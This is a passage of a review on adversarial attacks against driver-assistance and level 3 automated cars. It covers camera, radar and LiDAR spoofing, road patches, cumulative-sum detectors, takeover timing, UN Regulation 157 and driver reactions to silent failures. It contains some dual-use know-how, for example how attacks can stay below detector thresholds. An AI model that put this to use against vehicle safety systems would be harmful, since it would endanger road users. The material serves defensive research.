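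*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a mismatch between camera and radar at one moment may not show which sensor is unreliable. In the paper's tests, attacks on the camera did much more damage than attacks on the radar, which suggests that a car should not trust its camera by default. But a car that always used the shorter of the camera and radar distances would brake unnecessarily whenever an attacker faked the shorter one. The paper proposes estimating each sensor's reliability separately and using consistency over time as further evidence. It leaves the extra delay and computing load to future studies.

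Sensors can also be wrong when they agree. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that makes a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, report the same non-existent object in the same place. The attack deceived a current perception model in 85.5 per cent of cases across 400 recorded road scenes. The researchers inserted the false data directly into the recordings and built no physical equipment, so the figure assumes that both deceptions work and match perfectly. That would be much harder to achieve against a moving car on a real road. The attack is still a problem for cross-checking, because agreement between the sensors raises the system's confidence in the false object.

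### Looking for changes that a real road would not produce

*AdROD* (2026) detects attacks that hide signs by using the fact that a stop sign doesn't vanish as a car approaches it. In the cases the paper describes, an ordinary object detector tracks the altered sign easily from far away, but within a certain distance the alteration takes effect and the detector picks up the sign only occasionally. If the sign stays lost for more than a set number of images, the system treats it as suppressed and switches on a stronger defence.

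False activations arise because ordinary detectors also lose real signs for a few images and briefly report signs that are not there. When such a phantom disappears, it looks like a sign going missing. Waiting longer removes most false activations but delays the reaction. *RACF* (2026) describes an automated system that corrects false distance estimates and takes about 49 milliseconds per processing cycle. At that speed, a rule that waits for ten images takes about half a second to react. This delay hardly matters for a stop sign 50 metres ahead, but it uses up more than half the time available when a patch puts the car on the lane line in 0.9 seconds.

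The rule also works only if the camera has already found the sign. If the sign is hidden from the start, the camera has no track to lose, and a false sign that appears suddenly looks much like a real one coming into view.

The detector in *AD²* (2026) compares images across three cameras with overlapping views and between two successive moments, using a trained model to look for differences that normal driving would not produce. This should work well against attacks on the image data inside the car, particularly if the attacker reaches only one camera. A physical patch on the asphalt is harder to detect because every camera with a view of that piece of road records the same pattern, and the pattern moves through the images as a road surface should.

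How long an attack's effects last determines which checks that compare images over time can work. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), patches caused errors in three research systems built on vision-language models, and the errors lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive images. The paper concludes that filtering over time is ineffective against such attacks. This is true of a filter that smooths out single bad images, since a run of seven gets through. *AdROD* instead uses this persistence to detect attacks, because a long, unbroken failure distinguishes an attack from flicker.

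### Adding up small errors

The checks described so far look for something conspicuous. An attacker can avoid them by keeping the car's error small at any one moment and sustaining it for longer. A standard method for detecting such attacks is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up errors over time. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists it alongside simpler detectors that test each error on its own.

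Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, built such a detector for OpenPilot. A second model, trained on attack-free driving, looks at the last 0.2 seconds of data and predicts the right steering and acceleration. The error is the difference between its answer and OpenPilot's. A running total S then changes at each step:

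S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + error − b)

The allowance b covers the disagreement that occurs in normal driving. An error smaller than b lowers the total S, and a larger one raises it. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero, so an hour of good driving cannot offset the errors during a later attack. When S passes a threshold, the system raises the alarm, and in this design the second model takes over the controls.

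The following values are invented, with b set to 0.3 and the threshold to 1:

| Error at each step | Running total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 once, then 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | None |
| 0.8 throughout | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | Step 3 |
| 0.4 throughout | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.1 | Step 11 |
| 0.25 throughout | 0, 0, 0 and so on | Never |

A simple detector that reacted to any single error above 1 would do worse, raising a false alarm at the momentary 1.2 and missing the other three. The running total raises no alarm at the momentary error. With 20 steps a second, it detects the persistent error of 0.8 after 0.15 seconds and the persistent error of 0.4 after 0.55 seconds. The error of 0.25 could continue undetected for the whole journey.

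Lowering b to 0.2 would catch that last error, but only at step 21, a little over a second after it began. It would also make the system more prone to false alarms. If worn markings produced a disagreement of 0.28 at each step, the alarm would sound after 13 steps without an attack. Raising the threshold instead would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks, as *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) shows for a related type of detector.

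How small b can be depends on how well the car drives when it isn't under attack. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, OpenPilot came within 7 centimetres of a lane line without any attack. A detector for a car like that has to tolerate large errors, so an attacker can avoid detection by keeping the errors they cause within that tolerance.

The rule also depends on the second model being trustworthy, and Chen and colleagues assume that it gets clean data from an independent sensor. If it used the attacked camera, it would probably calculate much the same wrong steering as OpenPilot, so the error and the total would both stay near zero. The assumption is hard to meet for the position of lane lines, because the camera has no real substitute there. Chen and colleagues report how many simulated accidents the whole arrangement prevented, but not the detector's own false-alarm rate or detection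 delay, which are needed to judge whether it would be acceptable in a car.

### What the published rates mean on the road

*OT-DETECT* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the probability that the alarm goes off before the attack begins, and the detection delay as the time from the start of the attack to the first alarm. If the designer raises the alarm threshold, false alarms become less likely but detection takes longer. The accumulated-error rule is the fastest possible method when both the normal noise and the attack follow a bell curve. *OT-DETECT* reports that its own method is faster when they do not. This is relevant to cars because a camera's mistakes tend to cluster in glare, rain and roadworks.

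Drivers care how many false alarms they get per month of driving, and even a low error rate per image can produce too many. Suppose a detector checks 20 images a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. If every flagged image set off an alarm, the driver would hear one about every five seconds. To get down to one false alarm per 10,000 kilometres at 100 km/h, the detector could be wrong only once in 7.2 million checks. Requiring several suspicious images in a row helps a lot, but it adds delay, and it helps less when the same shadow or stain causes all the errors.

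### When the attacker knows the detector

Tests show a detector's best-case performance when the attacks are not designed to evade it. An attacker who has studied the software knows roughly where the detector's limits are and can stay below them. In a 2022 simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the false control commands stayed below the limits set by OpenPilot's safety checks.

*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) states the general point mathematically. The detector compares each measurement with the value the system predicted. As long as the attack changes that difference by less than the normal noise does, the detector raises alarms at exactly its usual false-alarm rate. A system that gives one false alarm every 10,000 kilometres would continue to do so under attack, so its alarm record would look normal.

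Hiding like this limits how fast the attacker can do harm. A car that moves sideways at 10 centimetres a second takes more than seven seconds to cover the 0.735 metres to a motorway lane line, which is a long time for a driver who is watching. The dirty-road patch moves a car that far in about one second. The attacker may also be unable to make the fine adjustments that hiding requires. Someone with access to the car's internal network can correct the false data from moment to moment, but someone who has stuck a patch to the road can't adjust it for each passing car.

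Slow attacks can still be dangerous. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of adaptive cruise control, gradually closing the gap often defeated even emergency braking that used an unaltered camera. The best design would probably set the automatic detector to catch fast errors and leave slow ones to the driver, but only if the driver is watching the road.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car meets one attack every 10 million kilometres, and that its detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 kilometres. Over 10 million kilometres, the detector would give about 1,000 false alarms and, almost certainly, one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real would be about one in a thousand.

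A person who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would get three false alarms every two years and meet an attack about once in 670 years. Detecting 100 per cent of attacks instead of 99 would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half of all alarms to be real, false alarms would have to be about a thousand times rarer.

Nobody knows the rate of attacks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues' 2024 review contains no confirmed malicious case on a public road, so one attack per 10 million kilometres may well be too high as an average. It could also be far too low for a given stretch of road on a given day, because a single patch affects every susceptible car that drives over it.

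How much false alarms matter depends on the warning the driver gets and how the car responds. A warning that the car is under attack would be wrong 999 times in 1,000, and drivers would soon stop believing it. A warning that lane detection is unreliable would be right much more often, since many of the "false" alarms would come from real mistakes caused by glare or worn paint. Drivers need to know that they can't trust the steering, but not why. Three unnecessary requests to look at the road in two years are a minor inconvenience, but three unnecessary emergency stops on a motorway would be dangerous. A car that responds to alarms by braking hard therefore needs a much stricter threshold, so it will miss more attacks.

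### An undetected attack at level 3

At level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching the road and may notice an attack that the car's detector misses. At level 3, the person may be reading, and so is unlikely to see the patch in advance or notice a slow drift. A violent swerve might still make the person look up, but by then the car could already be on the lane line.

Garcia and colleagues argue that drivers at level 3 need to know about these weaknesses so that they can predict when the AI might fail. That knowledge helps only if the driver is watching the road rather than, say, looking at a phone. However, in the same paper, they describe level 3 as allowing the driver to engage only when a takeover request comes, which is stricter than SAE's definition but probably close to how people would behave.

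When Zhang and colleagues asked the viewers of the dirty-road crash what would have helped a driver take over safely, 34 of the 43 wanted an alert. One suggested a chime for when the car could not detect part of the road ahead. The car in the video could not have given that alert, because its software had found a lane and was following it. Some viewers of the stop-sign video wanted the car to display the signs it had recognised. This would work even when the software gives no indication that it is wrong, but only if the driver compares the display with the road. A level 3 car issues a takeover request only when its own checks find a problem, and otherwise it keeps driving.

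## Taking over when the car asks

When the car's checks find a problem, the person in the driver's seat has to start driving. Researchers have timed handovers in well over a hundred studies, often in simulators and mostly with ordinary causes such as roadworks. Their results describe the best case for an attacked car, in which the request is genuine and comes early enough to be useful.

### Where the clock stops

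Someone who looks up from a phone when the warning sounds does several things in quick succession. Studies start the clock at the request but stop it at different points:

- Reaction time ends at the first response of any kind, such as a glance at the road.
- Hands-on time ends when the hands are back on the wheel.
- Takeover time ends at the first deliberate steering or braking input.
- The time needed to understand the scene ends when the driver knows what is happening and what is likely to follow, which may be well after the takeover.

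*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found that researchers use terms inconsistently. The same measure may be called "takeover time" in one paper and "takeover reaction time" in another. The international standard ends takeover time at the start of manual driving, which some researchers take to mean a hand on the wheel or the press of a button, and others the first meaningful input. Liang and colleagues use the first meaningful input, for which the usual threshold is turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent.

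Drivers seem to put their hands back on the wheel largely by reflex, and two of the studies in the review found that this takes about the same time in different situations. The time they take to decide what to do with the wheel varies much more, so a study that measures hands-on time will make drivers look quicker and more alike than they are.

Takeover time doesn't measure how well a driver understands the traffic situation, since a driver can turn the wheel by 2 degrees without having seen the lorry in the next lane. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 7 seconds to take over still had poor situation awareness.

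### How long drivers take

In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

Takeovers on real roads look faster than those in simulators. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers during tests of autonomous vehicles in California, and the four manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data and treat the gap as a warning about relying on simulators. The gap may also exist because test drivers are probably watching the road, which an ordinary level 3 user doesn't have to do.

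The review also shows what slows people down. In one experiment, dense traffic raised young drivers' average takeover time from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds, while a phone conversation made little difference. In another, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, though the first experiment found no clear effect of age. People watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual warning, but 1.88 seconds when the car added vibration.

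Drivers also tend to take longer when they have longer. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the automation stops driving or reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues list experiments by Gold, Shahini and Wu, each with colleagues, that tested several budgets:

| Experiment | Time budgets | Average takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| Gold (2013) | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
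| Shahini (2023) | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| Wu (2024) | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong and they were under no time pressure. The drivers had been either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more.

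The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but might have been much faster in an emergency, so that time does not show how quickly people can take over. It may still be relevant to an attack, because a driver who gets a request caused by a dirty-road patch looks up at an ordinary lane with a stain on it and sees no obvious reason to hurry.

### Why the average is the wrong design value

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. A car that allows only the average time will therefore give a large share of drivers too little time, especially those who are older, absorbed in something else or in heavy traffic.

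The older readers show how much the skew matters. Their average was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. The table compares how many takeovers would exceed a given budget if the times followed a symmetrical bell curve and if they followed a log-normal curve, a common model for skewed data:

| Time budget | Slower takeovers, bell curve | Slower takeovers, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
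| 4.33 s (the average) | 50% | 42% |
| 7 s | 7% | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two curves differ little at 7 seconds, but at 10 seconds the skewed curve gives about twelve times as many late takeovers. These percentages are only illustrative, since one experiment can't establish the exact shape of the tail. They are also based on the time of the driver's first deliberate input, and the driver must still steer or brake the car to safety after that.

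Eriksson and Stanton criticise other researchers for designing handovers around means and medians, and want manufacturers to allow for differences between drivers. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that they also warn against using data from emergencies to set the lead time for routine handovers.

### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues split the time budget into two parts:

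Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the driver to do something useful after taking control. The researchers' recommended budgets leave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds in the experiments they compare, so most of the budget is for what happens after the first input.

*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and that Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers 10. Recommendations in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers judge success differently, some by safety and others by comfort or efficiency.

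Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time helps until they have all they can use, and after that the overall outcome slowly worsens. Drivers may take an early request for a false alarm if they can't yet see the reason for it, and ignoring it could put them in danger later.

This curve is a hypothesis drawn from the literature, and nobody has fitted it to data. Its downward part depends heavily on counting comfort and efficiency as outcomes, because the review expects safety to stay high. The case against long budgets is much weaker than the case against very short ones. In one study the review cites, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

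A quick takeover isn't always a good one either. Louw and colleagues (2017) found that starting to avoid the hazard too late, given how fast the driver was closing on it, predicted crashes, but a long takeover time did not. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and then needs four more to work out what is wrong may be worse off than one who takes over after three seconds and brakes at once.

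### What the law requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand". The version in force since January 2023 requires the following sequence:

| Time | Requirement |
|---|---|
| When the system detects a failure or an unplanned event | The request starts immediately, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration |
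| After 4 s at the latest | The request becomes more insistent and must include a vibration or other physical signal |
| After 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the minimal-risk manoeuvre starts |
| During the manoeuvre | The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimal-risk manoeuvre at once.

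A car that holds 130 km/h for the full 10 seconds covers about 360 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres, so the car stops about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the request began. The car may slow down before the 10 seconds are up, which shortens the distance. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

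The car has to check that the driver can respond. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Any film or game on the car's screens must stop when a request begins, but the rule does not cover phones.

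In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in general, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The resulting draft UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties to the underlying agreement have six months to object, and the regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

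GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe and the monitoring of cars in use than on fixed tests with pass marks. The automation must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The details of Regulation 157 may change too, because the Council of the EU listed it among dozens of existing regulations for possible amendment at the June meeting.

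### What the ten seconds assume

Under Regulation 157, the car keeps driving itself while it waits for the driver to take over. This makes sense at the end of a motorway, where the automation still works and only the road ahead is unsuitable. But in an attack, the automation itself may be steering the car out of its lane, and another 10 seconds of automated driving could do more harm than good.

The exception for severe failures might help, but the regulation defines these mainly in terms of broken components, such as a control unit, and a camera filming a dirty-road patch is working normally. The manufacturer declares which severe failures trigger an immediate minimal-risk manoeuvre, so whether suspected false lane data would count depends largely on that declaration.

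Two other clauses are more relevant to attacks. One states that a single perception error without a failure "should not induce hazardous event", and the manufacturer has to describe how its design achieves this. The other states that cyberattacks must not reduce the system's effectiveness, which the manufacturer demonstrates by complying with UN Regulation 155. Neither specifies how much time the driver must have to take over during an attack.

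The time the driver has is the time to harm minus the time the car takes to detect the attack. Suppose detection takes half a second, roughly what a check needs if it waits for ten images. Using the times to harm from the tests on OpenPilot, the driver would have:

| Attack | Average time to harm | Time left after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-road patch | 0.9 s | 0.4 s |
| False command to steer left | 1.33 s | 0.83 s |
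| False command to brake | 2.77 s | 2.27 s |
| False command to accelerate | 5.03 s | 4.53 s |

Only the time in the last row is longer than the 2.72-second average takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis, and it leaves the driver less than 2 seconds to act after taking over. A level 3 car with better sensors and maps than OpenPilot might resist some of these attacks or deviate more slowly. But to give drivers 10 seconds, it would have to detect the attack and keep driving safely without the suspect data.

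Liang's dissertation treats adjustable time budgets as a solution only for planned, low-urgency takeovers. It argues that emergencies such as a sudden obstacle or a vehicle braking hard ahead call for an automated response.

### How an attack can affect the request

An attack can make a takeover request late, trigger one for the wrong reason, suppress it or forge it. The evidence for these four cases is uneven:

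| Request | What researchers have tested | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Late collision warnings in attacked level 2 cars; short time budgets without an attack | That a level 3 driver would fail in the same way |
| For the wrong reason | Attacks that make perception software report false objects | That these trigger unnecessary requests, and how drivers respond |
| Suppressed | Attacks on level 2 systems that caused no warning | That level 3 requests would also fail to appear |
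| Forged | An attack on the instrument panel of a heavy vehicle, without automation | That drivers would obey a false request |

A late request is the best supported of the four. In the earlier tests on the Camry and the Lexus, collision warnings came roughly half a second to two seconds before impact, if they came at all. The shortest time budget in the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate is 2 seconds. Mok and colleagues tested it in 2015 alongside 5 and 8 seconds, and recommended 5. A warning half a second before impact is far too late to expect a handover to work.

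An attacker could also create a less obvious hazard by triggering an unnecessary takeover request, without making the car steer wrongly. Obscuring the lane markings, for instance, could make the car request a takeover on a road it could otherwise handle. The driver then has to take over a car that was in no danger, perhaps in dense traffic. If the driver doesn't respond, the car will stop, possibly in its own lane, and under Regulation 157 the driver then can't switch the automation back on until the car has been restarted.

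False objects could also interfere after the driver has responded. The regulation lets the car reduce or suppress a driver's input when the system detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. Normally this protects a driver who swerves towards another vehicle. If that vehicle is a phantom, the car might resist a correction needed to prevent a real crash. No published test in this field has shown this happening, but the rule makes it possible.

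An attack can suppress a takeover request as a side effect. The regulation requires a request "upon detection", so it doesn't require one if the car detects nothing. In the 2022 simulation of false control commands, almost all the hazards occurred without an alert. An intruder inside the car's network might also block a request that the system had correctly issued, but this has only been argued, not demonstrated.

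Forging a takeover request would need similar access. An intruder could show the takeover message on the display while the automation is driving normally. During a genuine request, an attentive driver can switch the system off by taking hold of the wheel. Without a genuine request, the driver has to use the off switch, or steer, brake or accelerate firmly enough to override the system. A driver who responded to the forged message by only holding the wheel could believe that they were in control when the car was still driving itself. The regulation requires the car to show whether the system is active, but an intruder who can forge the takeover message may be able to forge that display too.

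The car's records could help investigators. Regulation 157 requires cars to log every takeover request with its cause, such as a system failure, an unplanned event or an unavailable driver. A forged takeover message should leave no such entry, because the driving system never issued it. But the times in the log only have to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse to show whether a request came before or after a 0.9-second drift.

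### Explaining the problem to the driver

If a plain alarm leaves the driver searching for the reason, the car could give the reason when it asks the driver to take over. Researchers at Penn State are studying this approach for attacks. Zhang and Xiong's 2023 grant summary, *Enhancing Situation Awareness of Adversary ML in Human-AI Collaboration*, describes plans to measure how attacks affect drivers' situation awareness, trust and takeover performance, and to design displays that help drivers.

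A 2025 simulator study by Li and colleagues carried out part of that plan at level 3. Each participant drove with the automation at different levels of reliability. The type of attack, and whether the car explained it, differed between participants. Explanations seemed to help more with some attacks than with others, but Li and colleagues have not yet reported how large the benefit was or whether anyone took over sooner.

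One plausible reason for such a difference is that the effects of some attacks are obvious without an explanation. In the earlier video survey, the crash was obvious, but most viewers missed the stop-sign violation. An explanation may add little about the crash but a great deal about the violation. The preliminary results are too limited to test this idea.

The evidence on explanatory displays in ordinary takeovers is firmer. The dataset *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) covers 64 people in a level 3 simulator, who used either a basic display or one that explained what the car was doing. The explanations did not significantly shorten takeover time in planned (p = 0.295) or unplanned (p = 0.340) takeovers. A small effect could still exist, since 64 people may be too few to detect it.

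The explanations did make the takeovers smoother. Variation in the car's sideways speed fell by 46 per cent and variation in steering angle by 58 per cent. Steadier steering could help during an attack that closes the gap to the vehicle ahead over several seconds, but the driver has no time to read an explanation when a patch puts the car on the lane line in 0.9 seconds.

People with the explanatory display also trusted the car much more and felt safer. The reported results show only that trust went up, although the dataset's description suggests that explanations may help drivers reach an appropriate level of trust. Whether more trust is good depends on how reliable the car is, and the study did not include attacks. An explanation generated from deceived sensors could sound clear and certain but be wrong. If the software detects a false lane, for example, the display might show that the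 car is moving left to follow the road.

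## Stepping in when the car gives no warning

Most attacks that researchers have tried on driver assistance caused silent failures or late warnings. Drivers are normally responsible for watching for such failures at levels 1 and 2, but at level 3 these failures are the worst case because the person may be looking away.

A takeover request gives the driver a clear starting signal. In a silent failure, time starts to run with the car's first wrong movement, which the driver may not notice for a while. The driver can save the car only if:

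time to notice + time to act + time for the manoeuvre < time to harm

Noticing ends when the driver realises the car is doing something wrong. Acting covers deciding what to do and getting hands or feet to the controls. The manoeuvre takes additional time, because a car drifting sideways keeps drifting briefly after the driver turns the wheel. Sato, Zhou and their colleagues assume a driver needs 2.5 seconds, which covers only noticing and acting.

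### How much time the driver has

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If an attack makes it accelerate sideways at a constant rate a, it moves ½at² metres in t seconds, so it reaches the lane line after

t = √(2 × 0.9 / a)

This takes 1.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and 1.3 seconds at 1 m/s². A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react is too late in both cases, and would have a chance only if the acceleration stayed below about 0.29 m/s². The dirty-road patch took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than either example.

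The real limit is tighter. By the time the driver starts to steer back, the car has built up sideways speed, and it keeps drifting until the correction has cancelled that speed. If the correction pushes the car back at b m/s², the driver must begin no later than

t = √(2 × 0.9 / (a × (1 + a/b)))

The table applies this to a firm and a gentle correction, and assumes that each takes full effect at once:

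| Sideways acceleration | Car reaches the line | Latest start, firm correction (3 m/s²) | Latest start, gentle correction (1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.90 s | 1.76 s | 1.55 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.34 s | 1.16 s | 0.95 s |

Drivers can't count on feeling such a drift. A gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, taken at 100 km/h, produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.8 m/s². A drift at 0.5 m/s² therefore feels much like the start of an ordinary bend, so the driver has to see that the car is veering on a straight road.

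Forward errors usually leave more room. Suppose a car is doing 50 mph (80 km/h) behind one doing 30 mph (48 km/h), and its adaptive cruise control fails to slow down. The gap shrinks by 8.9 metres every second. A driver who brakes after 2.5 seconds has lost 22 metres, and must shed the difference in speed within whatever is left:

| Gap at the start | Braking needed after 2.5 s | Braking needed after 1.5 s |
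|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.1 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
| 25 m | 15 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |

Light braking is enough from 60 metres. From 25 metres, the slower-reacting driver would need to brake at 15 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage, since an emergency stop on a dry road reaches only about 8 to 10 m/s². Reacting one second sooner would reduce the braking needed to a fairly firm level.

These figures assume the car holds its speed. If the attack also makes it accelerate at 1 m/s², the driver starting from 60 metres must brake at 1.9 m/s² instead of 1.1. The driver starting from 25 metres hits the vehicle ahead before touching the brake.

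### Steering back from the wrong lane

Experiments on silent failures show how drivers respond when the car gives no warning. Most of them simulate ordinary malfunctions rather than attacks, but a car that smoothly follows the wrong path looks much the same to the driver whatever the cause.

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested a sideways failure at level 2. They had first driven cars with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot along a winding country road and found that such systems can run into the oncoming lane in tight bends. A UN rule limits these systems to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², so they can hold a bend with a radius of 190 metres only up to about 86 km/h.

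The team then recreated the situation in a moving simulator. Each of 32 people travelled 8.7 kilometres with the automation working perfectly before the car entered a 190-metre bend too fast. It ran wide and crossed the centre line when an oncoming vehicle was 140 metres away and 2.75 seconds from a collision. A warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the line, 0.65 seconds earlier than in the real cars.

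One participant, who distrusted such systems, steered through the whole bend by hand. The other 31 all ended up in the oncoming lane. They stayed there for 1.91 seconds on average and covered 40 metres. At the line, 29 of them had their hands on or between their knees, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time. Their response took the following steps:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
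| From crossing the line to the first hand movement | 0.37 s |
| From the first hand movement to the start of steering | 0.44 s |
| From the start of steering to the largest steering angle | 0.65 s |

Together these come to about 1.5 seconds, well under the usual 2.5. But the researchers start timing when the front tyre touches the centre line, because participants said they felt the need to intervene when the car was close to the line or crossing it. The times therefore leave out everything before the tyre touches the line. A car that is slightly off course in a bend looks like a car taking the bend, and noticing the problem took drivers all the time they had before the car left its lane.

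Paula and colleagues conclude that nobody controlled the situation safely, which is right if leaving the lane counts as the harm. The result is better if the harm is a head-on collision, because the average driver was back in lane about 0.8 seconds before the two vehicles would have met. The paper does not report whether anyone collided. The same reactions could have led to a crash if traffic had been closer or if there had been a barrier in place of the oncoming lane.

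The conditions also favoured the drivers, and an inattentive driver would need longer. The drivers were 24 to 46 years old, had no other task, could see the oncoming vehicle before they reached the line, and had received regular reminders to touch the wheel.

Paula and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane on a straight road. Drivers steering by hand reacted after 0.69 seconds on average, and those using level 2 automation after 1.27 seconds, a difference of 0.58 seconds. Doing another activity while the automation was on added up to 0.3 seconds.

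By the limits in the first table, the average driver in either group would start steering in time at a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s². At 1 m/s², the average driver steering by hand would still be in time, but the average level 2 driver would miss even the 1.16-second limit for a firm correction. Both groups would probably react more slowly to a smooth drift, which gives drivers less to react to than an abrupt gust of wind. The level 2 times also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.61 seconds, so many drivers would have been slower than the average.

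### Not knowing which pedal to press

The second test by Paula and colleagues concerned phantom braking, in which emergency braking stops the car for an obstacle that isn't there. An attacker could cause this by creating a false object. The car warned of a collision with the nonexistent obstacle, but the real danger was a truck behind.

In this system, a driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Seven of the 32 participants did so before the car stopped. Nine did nothing, seven pressed the brake, and nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it. Half of the participants had read an information sheet, based on manufacturers' manuals, that explained how to override the system, but they did no better than the rest.

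Even the seven who succeeded were slow. They took 0.82 seconds on average to move the right foot, then another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. Some hesitated, and in the most extreme case the driver's foot went back and forth between the two pedals. The researchers acknowledge that seven people are too few for a reliable average. The more useful result is that drivers act faster when the correct action is familiar. Almost everyone in the bend steered back towards their lane because drivers do that every day, but hardly any have practised accelerating in response to a collision warning.

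### When the car misses something ahead

In another kind of silent failure, the car stays on its planned path but fails to detect something on it. Hiding attacks on perception software aim to cause this. In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 drivers each experienced six such failures in a simulated level 2 car. The car drove through a town and ignored hazards such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, or roadworks. In three of the six scenes, the hazard was hidden at first, as with a pedestrian behind an advertising board.

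The drivers intervened in 186 of the 218 events in the results and did nothing in the other 32, about one in seven. When they intervened, they had an average of 1.1 seconds left before the collision, although the hazard, or a clue to it such as the advertising board, had been visible for about ten seconds.

A car at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs about 12 metres to stop under full braking, so the average intervention would have been just in time at that speed. The standard deviation was almost a second, so many others would have been too late. The simulator paused as soon as a driver steered or braked, so Wang and colleagues count an intervention as a success without knowing whether it would have prevented the crash.

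Drivers had about a second less to spare when the hazard was hidden than when it was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day. They were also less likely to intervene at all under either condition. An attacker who can choose the place and time can exploit both differences.

The researchers also tested displays projected onto the view ahead. One group saw boxes around everything the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. During a failure there was no alarm, but the displays contained a clue, because the missed pedestrian had no box or the planned path ran through the pedestrian.

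Drivers who saw only the boxes reported better situation awareness than those with no display or those with both displays, perhaps because two overlays were too much to take in. Showing the planned path, with or without the boxes, raised trust in the car. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers intervened, but the statistical analysis suggests an indirect effect, in which the displays improved awareness and more aware drivers intervened more often. This indirect effect is plausible but not firmly established, because participants rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended.

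If an attack creates a false lane, the planned path might be the more useful display, since it would show that the car was about to leave the real lane before it moved. If an attack hides a sign or pedestrian, the missing box on the display could alert the driver. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks or steering faults, so both suggestions are guesses based on their design.

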